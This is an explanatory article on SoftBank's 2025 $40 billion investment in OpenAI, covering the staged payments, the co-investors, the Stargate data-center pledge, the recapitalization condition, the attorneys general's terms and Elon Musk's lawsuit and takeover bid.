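# The SoftBank-led $40 billion investment in OpenAI, 2025

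## What did SoftBank and OpenAI agree in March 2025, and what was the money for?

On March 31, 2025, SoftBank Group, a Japanese investment company, agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The deal valued OpenAI at $300 billion and was then the largest funding round for a private company. SoftBank promised half of the money outright, and the rest depended on OpenAI changing how it divided its profits among its owners, ordinarily by the end of the year.

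OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Elon Musk among its founders. In 2019 it added a business that could take investors' money but remained under the nonprofit's control. CNBC called this an "unusual hybrid structure" in *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record*, published by NBC Miami. The business was a "capped profit" company, in which investors could earn returns up to a ceiling and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. SoftBank's money was to go into OpenAI Global, LLC, a subsidiary within this structure.

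This was an odd proposition for venture investors, who expect many of their investments to fail and count on a few enormous successes to make up for the losses. A ceiling on returns limits what they can earn from those successes. Investors also couldn't buy control, which stayed with a charity. OpenAI had still raised a great deal of money. Microsoft had committed $13 billion by September 2024, according to a company filing that GeekWire described. In October 2024 OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, a figure given in Reuters' *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts*. Its venture backers held convertible notes, which would turn into shares if OpenAI restructured.

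SoftBank's *Toward the ASI Era*, part of its 2025 annual report, describes how the company started in 1981 as a software wholesaler and moved into broadband and mobile phones as technology changed. SoftBank's founder and chief executive, Masayoshi Son, also runs a series of technology funds called Vision Fund. Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, noted that analysts find it hard to predict SoftBank's results, which depend on how other companies perform. By 2025 SoftBank had made AI the center of its strategy. It expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI with human-level intelligence, within a few years, and regarded OpenAI as the company closest to it. SoftBank Vision Fund 2 had already invested $2.2 billion in OpenAI since September 2024.

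According to *OpenAI close to finalizing $40 billion SoftBank-led funding, Bloomberg News reports* (Pardesi, 2025), Reuters had reported in January 2025 that SoftBank was in talks to lead a round of up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation. Both figures were unchanged when the deal was signed in March.

### The signed terms

SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), issued on April 1, Japan time, gives the fullest public account of the terms. SoftBank would pay $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI Global did not meet the announcement's "Funding Conditions."

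SoftBank planned to syndicate up to $10 billion of the investment to other investors and put in the other $30 billion itself. Ghaffary (2025) reported the split at each closing in a Bloomberg story, *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, citing a person familiar with the agreement. SoftBank's annual report later gave the same figures for its own share.

| Planned investment, if OpenAI met the conditions | First closing, April 2025 | Second closing, December 2025 | Total |
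|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | $7.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $30 billion |
| Co-investors | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion |

SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI and had only begun talking to institutional investors about the syndicated part. On the published terms, SoftBank was therefore more responsible than OpenAI for finding co-investors.

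On March 31, OpenAI had a signed promise of the money, and the first $10 billion arrived on April 15. OpenAI's announcement left out the "up to" before $40 billion, and CNBC reported in its headline that the round had already closed.

SoftBank and OpenAI also quoted the same valuation in different ways. SoftBank gave the pre-money figure of $260 billion, which is what the parties judged OpenAI to be worth before the new investment. OpenAI gave the post-money figure of $300 billion, which includes the $40 billion investment. An investor's share of the company is its payment divided by the post-money valuation, so SoftBank's intended $30 billion would buy 10% of OpenAI, and the round as a whole would buy a little over 13%.

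Those fractions hold only if the full $40 billion arrived and the investors' claims became ordinary equity. While the profit cap remained, a 10% stake entitled an investor to less than 10% of any future earnings.

OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $300 billion, which Reuters and Bloomberg both described as nearly doubling. But the $300 billion included the $40 billion of new money. For an investor who already had a stake in October, the better comparison is between $157 billion and $260 billion, a rise of about two thirds in six months.

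The previous record was the $14 billion that Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, raised in 2018, according to data from the research firm PitchBook reported by NBC Miami. The e-cigarette maker Juul ranked next in that data with $12.8 billion, followed by the ride-hailing company DiDi with $10.8 billion. OpenAI's round was nearly three times the size of Ant's, but the April payment alone would have ranked below all three, so the record depended on the December payment. OpenAI broke its own record in February 2026 with a round in which the lead investors put up $110 billion, according to SoftBank's law firm, Morrison Foerster (2026).

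### What SoftBank held

SoftBank got "convertible interest rights" in OpenAI Global for its money because the shares it wanted did not exist yet. These rights were to turn into shares in two steps.

The rights would convert into convertible preferred shares of a new entity if OpenAI completed a recapitalization, in which it would replace its existing financial claims, including their profit caps, with new ones. If that entity then went public, the preferred shares would automatically convert into common stock.

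The preferred shares were to carry a "1x liquidation preference". SoftBank did not define the term, but it is a standard one in venture capital. It normally means that if somebody buys the company or winds it up, the preferred shareholders can take back one times what they paid before the common shareholders receive anything. Suppose SoftBank holds a tenth of OpenAI, for which it paid $30 billion, and a buyer acquires the whole company for $150 billion. A tenth of the price is $15 billion. With the preference SoftBank can claim its $30 billion instead, and the common shareholders bear the difference. If the buyer pays $600 billion, SoftBank does better to convert to common stock and take its tenth, $60 billion. The two choices are worth the same at $300 billion, the post-money valuation. (The example leaves out OpenAI's debts and any other investors with a prior claim.)

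The protection applies only if OpenAI is sold or wound up. It does not cover a fall in OpenAI's estimated value while SoftBank still holds the shares, and it ends when the company goes public, because the shares that carry it then become common stock. An investor who bought in at a $300 billion valuation could still lose heavily if OpenAI went public at a much lower one.

SoftBank also did not say what would happen to the rights if OpenAI never recapitalized. SoftBank and its first co-investors still put in the April money, more than eight months before the deadline. Until the recapitalization, they owned a claim on shares that might never exist.

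### The co-investors

SoftBank named none of the co-investors in its announcement. The next day, they were widely reported to be Microsoft and three investment firms, Coatue, Altimeter and Thrive. Reuters attributed the names to one person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg listed the same four in a passage that relied on an unnamed person who knew the agreement, and CNBC cited no source. The three newsrooms may well have obtained the same information separately, or even from the same person. A few days earlier, Bloomberg had listed Coatue, Altimeter, Founders Fund and the hedge fund Magnetar Capital. Ghaffary reported that Founders Fund and Magnetar were still in talks when SoftBank signed, and that Magnetar might invest up to $1 billion.

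Microsoft was already OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power. None of the three outlets gave an amount for its contribution, but Microsoft's filings suggest that any new money was modest. The company reported total commitments to OpenAI of $13 billion in September 2024. A filing a year later, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*, gave the same total, with $11.6 billion paid. Microsoft could have joined the April payment with money it had already promised, or with a sum too small to change the rounded total. It did not keep pace with the other investors. The newsletter Deep Quarry quotes Microsoft as putting its stake at 27% in October 2025, or 32.5% excluding the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

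Better information on the syndicate came in the summer. On August 1, 2025, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had secured $8.3 billion from a group of investors that the firm Dragoneer led with $2.8 billion of its own. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI's latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed*, repeated the list of participants:

- the private equity firms Blackstone and TPG, and the fund manager T. Rowe Price, all new to OpenAI
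- Fidelity, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund
- Thrive, Coatue, D1 Capital Partners and Tiger Global

Microsoft and Altimeter are missing from it. Smith called the $8.3 billion a fresh round, but the valuation was the same $300 billion, and a later Fortune (2025) story counted the money as part of the $40 billion round. The sums fit that reading. Co-investors had put in $2.5 billion in April, leaving $7.5 billion of the planned $10 billion, and $8.3 billion is $0.8 billion more than that. In the same month, SoftBank raised the maximum for the round to $41 billion, Axios (2025) reported.

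Investors had asked for about five times as much as was on offer, and some early backers were annoyed at how little they got. In March, the analyst Gil Luria had told Reuters that the investors willing to support OpenAI's ambitions "may be largely limited to SoftBank". By August many others were willing, at least at that price and for sums of a few billion dollars, but none offered close to $30 billion.

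### What the money was for

OpenAI said in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) that the money would let it push AI research further, expand its computing infrastructure and build better tools for the 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week. It did not say how much would go to each. SoftBank said it wanted to support OpenAI's growth and capture the benefits of that growth in the value of its own holdings. It added that progress toward AGI needed "massive computing power".

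These were statements of intent. The terms SoftBank published do not require OpenAI to spend the money on research or data centers, or to spend it by any date, though the full contract may say more. The only condition SoftBank made public concerned how OpenAI divided its profits, and up to $20 billion of the investment depended on it.

The only more specific figure came from a CNBC story on NBC Miami, which cited one unnamed person as saying that about $18 billion of the funding would go toward OpenAI's commitment to Stargate. That would have been about 45% of the full $40 billion round, or 90% if the round were cut to $20 billion.

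Stargate was the data center project that President Donald Trump had presented at the White House on January 21, 2025. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described it as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, beginning with $100 billion "immediately". The first shareholders were to be SoftBank, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an investor from the United Arab Emirates. SoftBank took financial responsibility, OpenAI took operational responsibility, and Son was chairman.

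The four shareholders were expected to supply only part of the first $100 billion. SoftBank was also to raise debt from outside lenders, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025). SoftBank later told its own shareholders that outside investors would help to finance each site, keeping its contribution "limited relative to the total project scale". Mascarenhas and Efrati, in *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told colleagues the two companies would each put in $19 billion of equity. Reuters' *OpenAI, SoftBank each commit $19 billion to Stargate AI data center* added, from the same report, that each would hold 40% of the venture. If ownership was proportional to investment, total equity would be about $47.5 billion, leaving lenders to supply a little more than half of the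 first $100 billion.

CNBC's $18 billion and Altman's $19 billion are close enough that they probably refer to the same pledge. If things had gone to plan, SoftBank would have paid its own half of the two companies' pledge directly and much of OpenAI's half through this investment.

### What became of the Stargate pledge

Stargate did not go to plan. By July 2025, OpenAI was renting data centers in deals that did not involve SoftBank, including one at more than $30 billion a year, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*. The partners had described Stargate as "a new company" in January, but when they announced five new sites in September, they called it OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform" in a joint statement published by SoftBank (2025).

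In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported on the original venture, citing three people involved in it. According to The Decoder's summary, *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, the venture had hired no staff and was developing no data centers, and the partners had been arguing over who was responsible for what. According to fnnews (2026), which covered the same report, OpenAI had tried to build data centers by itself, but lenders doubted that it could repay them. OpenAI then signed separate deals with Oracle and SoftBank, under which those companies would own the sites and OpenAI would control their design.

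Work was under way at all seven Stargate sites in April 2026, according to *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI based on satellite images and public records. Only the site at Abilene, Texas, was running, at an estimated 0.6 gigawatts out of more than 9 planned. Epoch expected SoftBank to own the hardware at two of the sites and Oracle at the other five. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a larger deal, a 20-year lease with the SoftBank company SB Energy at a planned 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. OpenAI's share is up to about 8 gigawatts, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that the first 800 megawatts are due in 2028.

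OpenAI had planned to own part of Stargate, but it will instead rent Stargate's computing power over many years. There is no good evidence that it ever put $18 billion or $19 billion of equity into a joint company.

SoftBank's money can be traced only in outline because it was mixed with OpenAI's revenue and the other funds in its accounts. *OpenAI's First Half Results*, by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, reports that OpenAI used up $2.5 billion of cash in the first half of 2025, largely on research and running ChatGPT. The April payment alone would have covered that four times over. The writer Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for the whole year, which the *Financial Times* verified. His article, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, lists revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. The costs included $19.18 billion for research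 and development and $7.5 billion in direct costs of providing OpenAI's products. OpenAI also spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, which it had not mentioned in March among its purposes for the money.

Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion, about half of OpenAI's total costs. In 2025, at least, OpenAI's spending on computing went largely to its longtime supplier. The accounts also show a net loss of $38.5 billion, but that is a poor guide to spending. It includes a $41.55 billion charge that came mainly from changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants, which used no cash.

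At the end of December OpenAI had just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash. SoftBank had made its $22.5 billion payment that month, so OpenAI probably still had much of the money in the bank.

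## What did OpenAI have to change to receive the full amount?

In its April 1 announcement, SoftBank promised the larger second payment on condition that OpenAI Global "completes a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025. The deadline could move to early 2026 "in certain circumstances", which SoftBank did not describe.

A company's economic waterfall is the order in which it pays profits to its owners and the limits on what each can receive. At OpenAI, those limits were the profit caps. SoftBank did not mention the caps by name, but it expected its rights to become shares, so in practice it was asking for ordinary equity with no profit cap.

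CNBC described the condition differently, reporting in a story published on NBC Miami that SoftBank could cut its investment if OpenAI "doesn't restructure into a for-profit entity". But OpenAI Global was already a for-profit entity, and SoftBank called it "the for-profit subsidiary of OpenAI, Inc." in the same sentence as the condition. SoftBank's published terms also did not require the nonprofit to give up control of the business. The mix-up is understandable because OpenAI was also planning to make the for-profit arm independent of the nonprofit. Ghaffary reported that it meant to do so by the end of the year, which was also SoftBank's deadline.

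### What OpenAI stood to lose

| | Funding Conditions met | Funding Conditions not met |
|---|---|---|
| First closing | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second closing | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Whole round | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| SoftBank's own share, after syndication in April | $30 billion | $17.5 billion |

The bottom right figure depends on a syndication clause. At the second closing, co-investors' money would replace SoftBank's only if OpenAI met the conditions. Otherwise, SoftBank would owe the full $10 billion, however many co-investors it found. Co-investors had covered $2.5 billion of the April payment, so SoftBank's total would have come to $17.5 billion.

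Most press reports put SoftBank's reduced contribution at $20 billion. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said "up to" $20 billion, which is the most SoftBank would have owed if no other investor had joined it in April. CNBC had to correct the minimum it first reported for SoftBank.

The size of the threatened cut therefore depends on what is counted. The guaranteed round would have halved. SoftBank's own share would have fallen by a third, from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to press figures. If co-investors had still put in their $10 billion on top of that, the round would have totaled $30 billion, a quarter less than planned. Ghaffary's source said OpenAI could look for other investors to add to SoftBank's reduced sum, so it might have recovered part of the loss.

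Even without the change, SoftBank would have paid another $10 billion in December for claims that were still subject to the profit caps. SoftBank's announcement gave only one pre-money valuation, with no discount if the change didn't happen.

Investors in the October 2024 round had already given OpenAI two years to restructure, or until about October 2026, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). SoftBank's terms moved the effective deadline forward by roughly nine months.

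### The first plan and the reversal

On December 27, 2024, three months before SoftBank signed, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would issue ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would receive some of them in exchange for its existing claims, at a valuation set by independent advisers.

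The same plan would have ended the nonprofit's authority over the business. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The plan would therefore have changed both who received the profits and who was in charge, but SoftBank's published condition covered only the profits.

Most of the early objections concerned control and the charity's assets. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan. Brundage worried that having a rich nonprofit alongside it would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company". The Markup (2025) reported in January that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had asked OpenAI how it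 intended to transfer assets out of the charity. On April 9, nine days after the SoftBank deal, a group of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders petitioned Bonta to intervene.

On May 5 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control, dropping its plan to end that control. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, said OpenAI had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps, and Sam Altman wrote to employees that it was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". SoftBank's published terms required this change to the capital structure but did not require the nonprofit to give up control.

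SoftBank's shareholders and the press were not sure that SoftBank would agree. At the May 13 results meeting, transcribed in SoftBank's *SFTBY Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, a Yomiuri newspaper reporter asked Goto whether the change affected the investment. Goto replied that nothing had really changed, that it was not "a wrong direction", and that SoftBank had expected it. He said SoftBank was investing in the business, which could still grow under a nonprofit parent. Asked whether the event that would cut the round to $20 billion had occurred, Goto said no. According to CNBC's report on NBC DFW, this was SoftBank's first public approval of the revised plan, and Goto repeated the year-end deadline.

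Altman had already said much the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) cites him as the source for SoftBank's renewed commitment to invest up to $30 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quotes him as saying the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us".

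Goto had good reason to sound calm in front of shareholders, and it is hard to know whether SoftBank had expected the nonprofit to stay in control. Bloomberg's source had said the opposite in April. But the March terms fit Goto's account. If SoftBank had needed the nonprofit to give up control, the Funding Conditions would probably have required it.

### Winning Microsoft's consent

Goto also warned that other stakeholders might intervene and that SoftBank could do nothing about it. The most important stakeholder was Microsoft, whose approval OpenAI needed. In May the *Financial Times* called Microsoft the key holdout, according to NBC DFW.

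OpenAI and Microsoft did not reach a deal until October, and on October 28 OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft supported the recapitalization. Under the deal, Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and include models built after OpenAI reaches AGI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. If OpenAI declares that it has built AGI, an independent panel of experts must verify the claim, and Microsoft keeps its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel does so.

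Microsoft made concessions too. It gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and agreed to let OpenAI develop some products with other companies. Microsoft is also free to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

SoftBank's deadline probably strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position. Each month of delay brought OpenAI closer to losing $20 billion, while Microsoft risked much less by waiting.

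### The attorneys general's terms

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could also have taken OpenAI to court and kept it there past the end of the year. Delaware had authority because OpenAI had incorporated its nonprofit there. Its attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California had authority because it supervises charitable assets held in the state.

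Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review on October 9, 2024, before OpenAI published its first plan, and hired the investment bank Moelis to study the finances. Jennings issued a statement of no objection on October 28, 2025. The day before, the California Attorney General (2025) had signed a memorandum with OpenAI containing similar terms:

- The nonprofit holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them.
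- On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board.
- Within a year, at least one more nonprofit director must also stay off that board.
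- The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, agree to a takeover or sell material assets.
- The PBC must provide the nonprofit with research, technology and staff free of charge, as far as the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission.

The PBC also has to publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow. OpenAI promises in the Charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first.

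Under these terms, the nonprofit's control is not permanent, because its board can choose to give up the Class N shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or any serious weakening of those shares. The notice period gives Bonta time to investigate and sue, but he cannot veto these changes.

OpenAI formally notified Bonta's office of the recapitalization on October 10 and 13. On October 25, The Information reported, citing one person, that SoftBank's board had approved the remaining $22.5 billion as long as OpenAI completed its restructuring. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank approves remaining US$22bil of OpenAI investment*. If the report is right, the board kept that condition even though the restructuring was nearly complete.

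### What each owner received

Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced on October 28 that OpenAI had completed the recapitalization, about two months before the deadline. The for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. At the $500 billion valuation OpenAI then had, ownership looked like this:

| Owner | Stake | Value |
|---|---|---|
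| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Other investors, and current and former employees | 47% | $235 billion |

SoftBank belongs to the last group and owned about 11% of OpenAI after the December payment, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Altman received no stake.

The Foundation also got a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* reports that the warrant has a 15-year term and depends on the share price growing more than tenfold, and that OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers.

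Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how well OpenAI does. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, compares the nonprofit's old and new claims. News reports in 2023 put the nonprofit's direct stake at about 2%, and it was also entitled to all profits above the caps. In January 2025, the press reported a proposed stake of about $30 billion, so $130 billion was a big improvement on the first plan. But OpenAI has never published the details of the caps, so outsiders can't calculate what the nonprofit gave up.

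An invented figure shows what is at stake. Suppose the caps had allowed everyone except the nonprofit to collect $2 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid its owners $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $20 billion under the old arrangement, and a 26% stake would bring it $260 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the old claim would have brought in about $8 trillion and the new one $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. Leaving the warrant aside, the old claim becomes the better one at about $2.7 trillion. (The example also ignores new shares, which would dilute the 26%.)

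The Foundation is therefore much richer if OpenAI is an ordinary success, even a very large one, but poorer if AGI produces enormous profits, the extreme case for which OpenAI had designed the caps. SoftBank said it was investing in that extreme case.

### Did investors push the nonprofit into giving up protections?

The best evidence that investors required structural changes is OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which its lawyers sent to Bonta on May 15. They wrote that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure, and that the investments it did secure "are conditioned on near-term structure changes". The lawyers were defending the restructuring, and argued that OpenAI could not match its rivals' spending with donations or unusual securities. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. If OpenAI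 fell behind, the lawyers argued, companies with no charitable mission would be the ones to develop AGI.

Critics thought the nonprofit was giving away what it held in trust for the public. In a court filing quoted in the same letter, a group of former employees had called the existing structure a "fundamental safeguard" against OpenAI straying from its mission. Others told Fortune (2025) that profits meant for charity might end up with investors, founders and staff.

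The critics are right that investors forced OpenAI to remove its profit caps, since SoftBank made up to $20 billion depend on the change. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI could have raised the money otherwise. By August 2025 it had secured more than $18 billion of the round with the caps still in place, but those investors were buying claims that they expected to become shares. SoftBank's agreement to pay $10 billion in December even if the caps remained is a slightly better test. It suggests that OpenAI could raise some money with the caps in place, though perhaps only from investors who still hoped they would be removed later, and there is little sign that it could have raised $40 billion.

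OpenAI restored nonprofit control to its plan in May 2025, and SoftBank publicly accepted the change eight days later, so ending that control cannot have been necessary to get SoftBank's money. OpenAI had not quite claimed that it was. In December 2024 it wrote that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", and a company can issue ordinary shares while a nonprofit parent appoints its board.

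The nonprofit kept less control than it had before. *Not For Private Gain* describes its earlier role as "management-level" control over the whole business. The Foundation now appoints directors and can block decisions on safety and security, but on other matters, such as lobbying, the PBC's directors may balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation may dismiss no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow the October stakes, they would need Microsoft's support to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, because the rest of them held only 47%. With Microsoft they would have had 74%, so nearly all of them would have had to agree.

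Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. This overlooks the nonprofit board's firing of Altman in November 2023, though he soon returned and most of the directors who had opposed him left. Weissman's doubt also applies to the new structure. When the recapitalization closed, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so nearly all the people supervising the company also ran it. Investors do not appear to have asked for this overlap.

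Microsoft's earlier license excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could keep such a system off the market if that seemed best for humanity. This protection ended because of Microsoft rather than SoftBank, and *Not For Private Gain* calls its end "a poignant loss". Microsoft obtained rights to post-AGI models in the same agreement in which it consented to the recapitalization, and OpenAI needed that consent to meet SoftBank's condition.

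## Could Elon Musk's lawsuit and bid have cost OpenAI the money?

By the time SoftBank signed, Elon Musk had asked a court to block OpenAI's recapitalization and had bid for the nonprofit's assets. Either move could have endangered the second closing. If the court had blocked the recapitalization until after SoftBank's deadline, the round would have shrunk from $40 billion to $20 billion. The bid might have raised the compensation owed to the nonprofit, leaving less of the company for everyone else.

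### The charitable trust claim

Musk wanted control of OpenAI's planned for-profit arm and left the board in 2018 after the other founders disagreed, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He had donated $38 million to OpenAI, according to the figure used at trial. In 2023 he started a competitor, xAI. He first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew the case that June, a day before a hearing, according to OpenAI's counterclaims (OpenAI, 2025). In August 2024 he sued again in federal court, eventually bringing 26 claims, including antitrust violations and racketeering.

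Two claims against OpenAI reached a jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On the first, Musk argued that he had given his money for a particular charitable purpose, and that Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, had betrayed it by building a for-profit business. On the second, he argued that they had made themselves rich in the process. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping them.

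The charitable trust claim was the one that threatened SoftBank's payment, because it gave a court grounds to stop the restructuring. On November 29, 2024, Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, which would hold things as they were until trial. He wanted it to bar any step toward converting OpenAI into a for-profit, and to bar the nonprofit and its subsidiaries from transferring material assets. The request was probably broad enough to cover the recapitalization SoftBank wanted.

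Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2025, less than four weeks before SoftBank signed. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that they are likely to win, that they will suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance of hardship favors them and that it is in the public interest. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she called Musk's chance of winning on this claim "a toss-up". Musk had no contract or gift document, only emails and social media posts. In one email exchange from September 2017, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive", but OpenAI had evidence that Musk had considered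 turning it into a for-profit himself.

The rest of her reasoning was worse for OpenAI. If Musk's donations had created a trust, she wrote, the other three tests would favor him. She agreed that using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a for-profit does "significant and irreparable harm". His request for an injunction therefore depended on whether the trust existed, as Fortune (2025) pointed out that week. According to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), the Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest thought the judge saw a possible "serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan but wanted more evidence before stopping it.

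Gonzalez Rogers also offered to try this claim in the fall of 2025, although she expected the full case to take until 2027 or 2028. A fall trial would have ended before or near SoftBank's deadline. When SoftBank signed on March 31, OpenAI therefore faced a real chance of losing in court while half of the round was still unpaid.

OpenAI seems to have carried most of the risk that a court would block its restructuring. SoftBank published no exception to its Funding Conditions for that outcome. A lawsuit may have been one of the undisclosed circumstances that could move the deadline to early 2026, but a few extra months would not have helped if a court had blocked the restructuring permanently.

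An order could also have cost OpenAI money it had already raised. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in its counterclaims that investors in recent rounds had insisted on conditions in case the company failed to simplify its capital structure. Some could drop funding commitments, as SoftBank could, and others could redeem their investment with interest. The redemption right probably belonged to investors in the October 2024 round, since SoftBank did not mention one in its own terms.

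### Why no court order came in time

By August 2025 the court had scheduled the trial for 2026 instead of the fall, The American Bazaar reported. The trial opened on April 27, 2026, six months after OpenAI completed the recapitalization and after SoftBank made its last payment in December 2025.

OpenAI disclosed its revised restructuring plan in September 2025, several weeks before the restructuring closed, so Musk had time to ask for a second preliminary injunction. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), he did not try to stop the restructuring, or amend his complaint afterwards to have it reversed. OpenAI was arguing against Musk in the case, but a false claim would be easy to detect because any motion would be in the court's records. David Schizer, Musk's own expert on nonprofits, testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings, not this one.

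A second request to block the restructuring would also have been harder to win. In 2024 Musk had argued that OpenAI lacked the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but by the end of October 2025 both had agreed to let the restructuring go ahead. The danger to the investment was therefore greatest in the spring of 2025, and it shrank with the later trial date, OpenAI's reversal in May and the terms agreed with the attorneys general.

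### The $97.4 billion offer

On February 10, 2025, six days after the hearing on the injunction, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter offering $97.375 billion for all of the nonprofit's assets. Musk led the buyers, who included xAI and investment firms such as Baron Capital, Valor and Atreides. The assets included the nonprofit's authority over the business and its claim on future profits, so the group was bidding for control of OpenAI. The lawyer said the buyers would match or exceed any higher bid. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer on February 14.

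The offer could cause trouble even if OpenAI rejected it. If the independent advisers valuing the nonprofit's claims proposed a much lower figure, they would now have to explain to the attorneys general why the charity should take less than a bidder had publicly offered.

Musk's offer equaled about 37% of the $260 billion pre-money valuation that SoftBank agreed to in March. The $30 billion stake that the press had reported in January equaled less than 12% of it. The example below divides the $300 billion post-money valuation at each price, assuming that OpenAI receives the full $40 billion and SoftBank's price stays fixed.

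| Owner | Nonprofit receives $30 billion | Nonprofit receives $97.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI nonprofit | $30 billion | $97.4 billion |
| SoftBank and its co-investors | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Microsoft, earlier investors and employees | $230 billion | $162.6 billion |
| Total | $300 billion | $300 billion |

At the higher price, the existing owners would have held $67.4 billion less, a reduction of about 29%. SoftBank would have lost nothing directly, because it had agreed on a price for the whole company and not on how the other owners would divide the rest. But the higher price could have threatened its payment indirectly. Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI needed, had more reason to hold out if a larger share was going to the nonprofit, and a long enough argument over the division could have run past the deadline. SoftBank might also have had to accept a smaller stake to keep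 the others on board.

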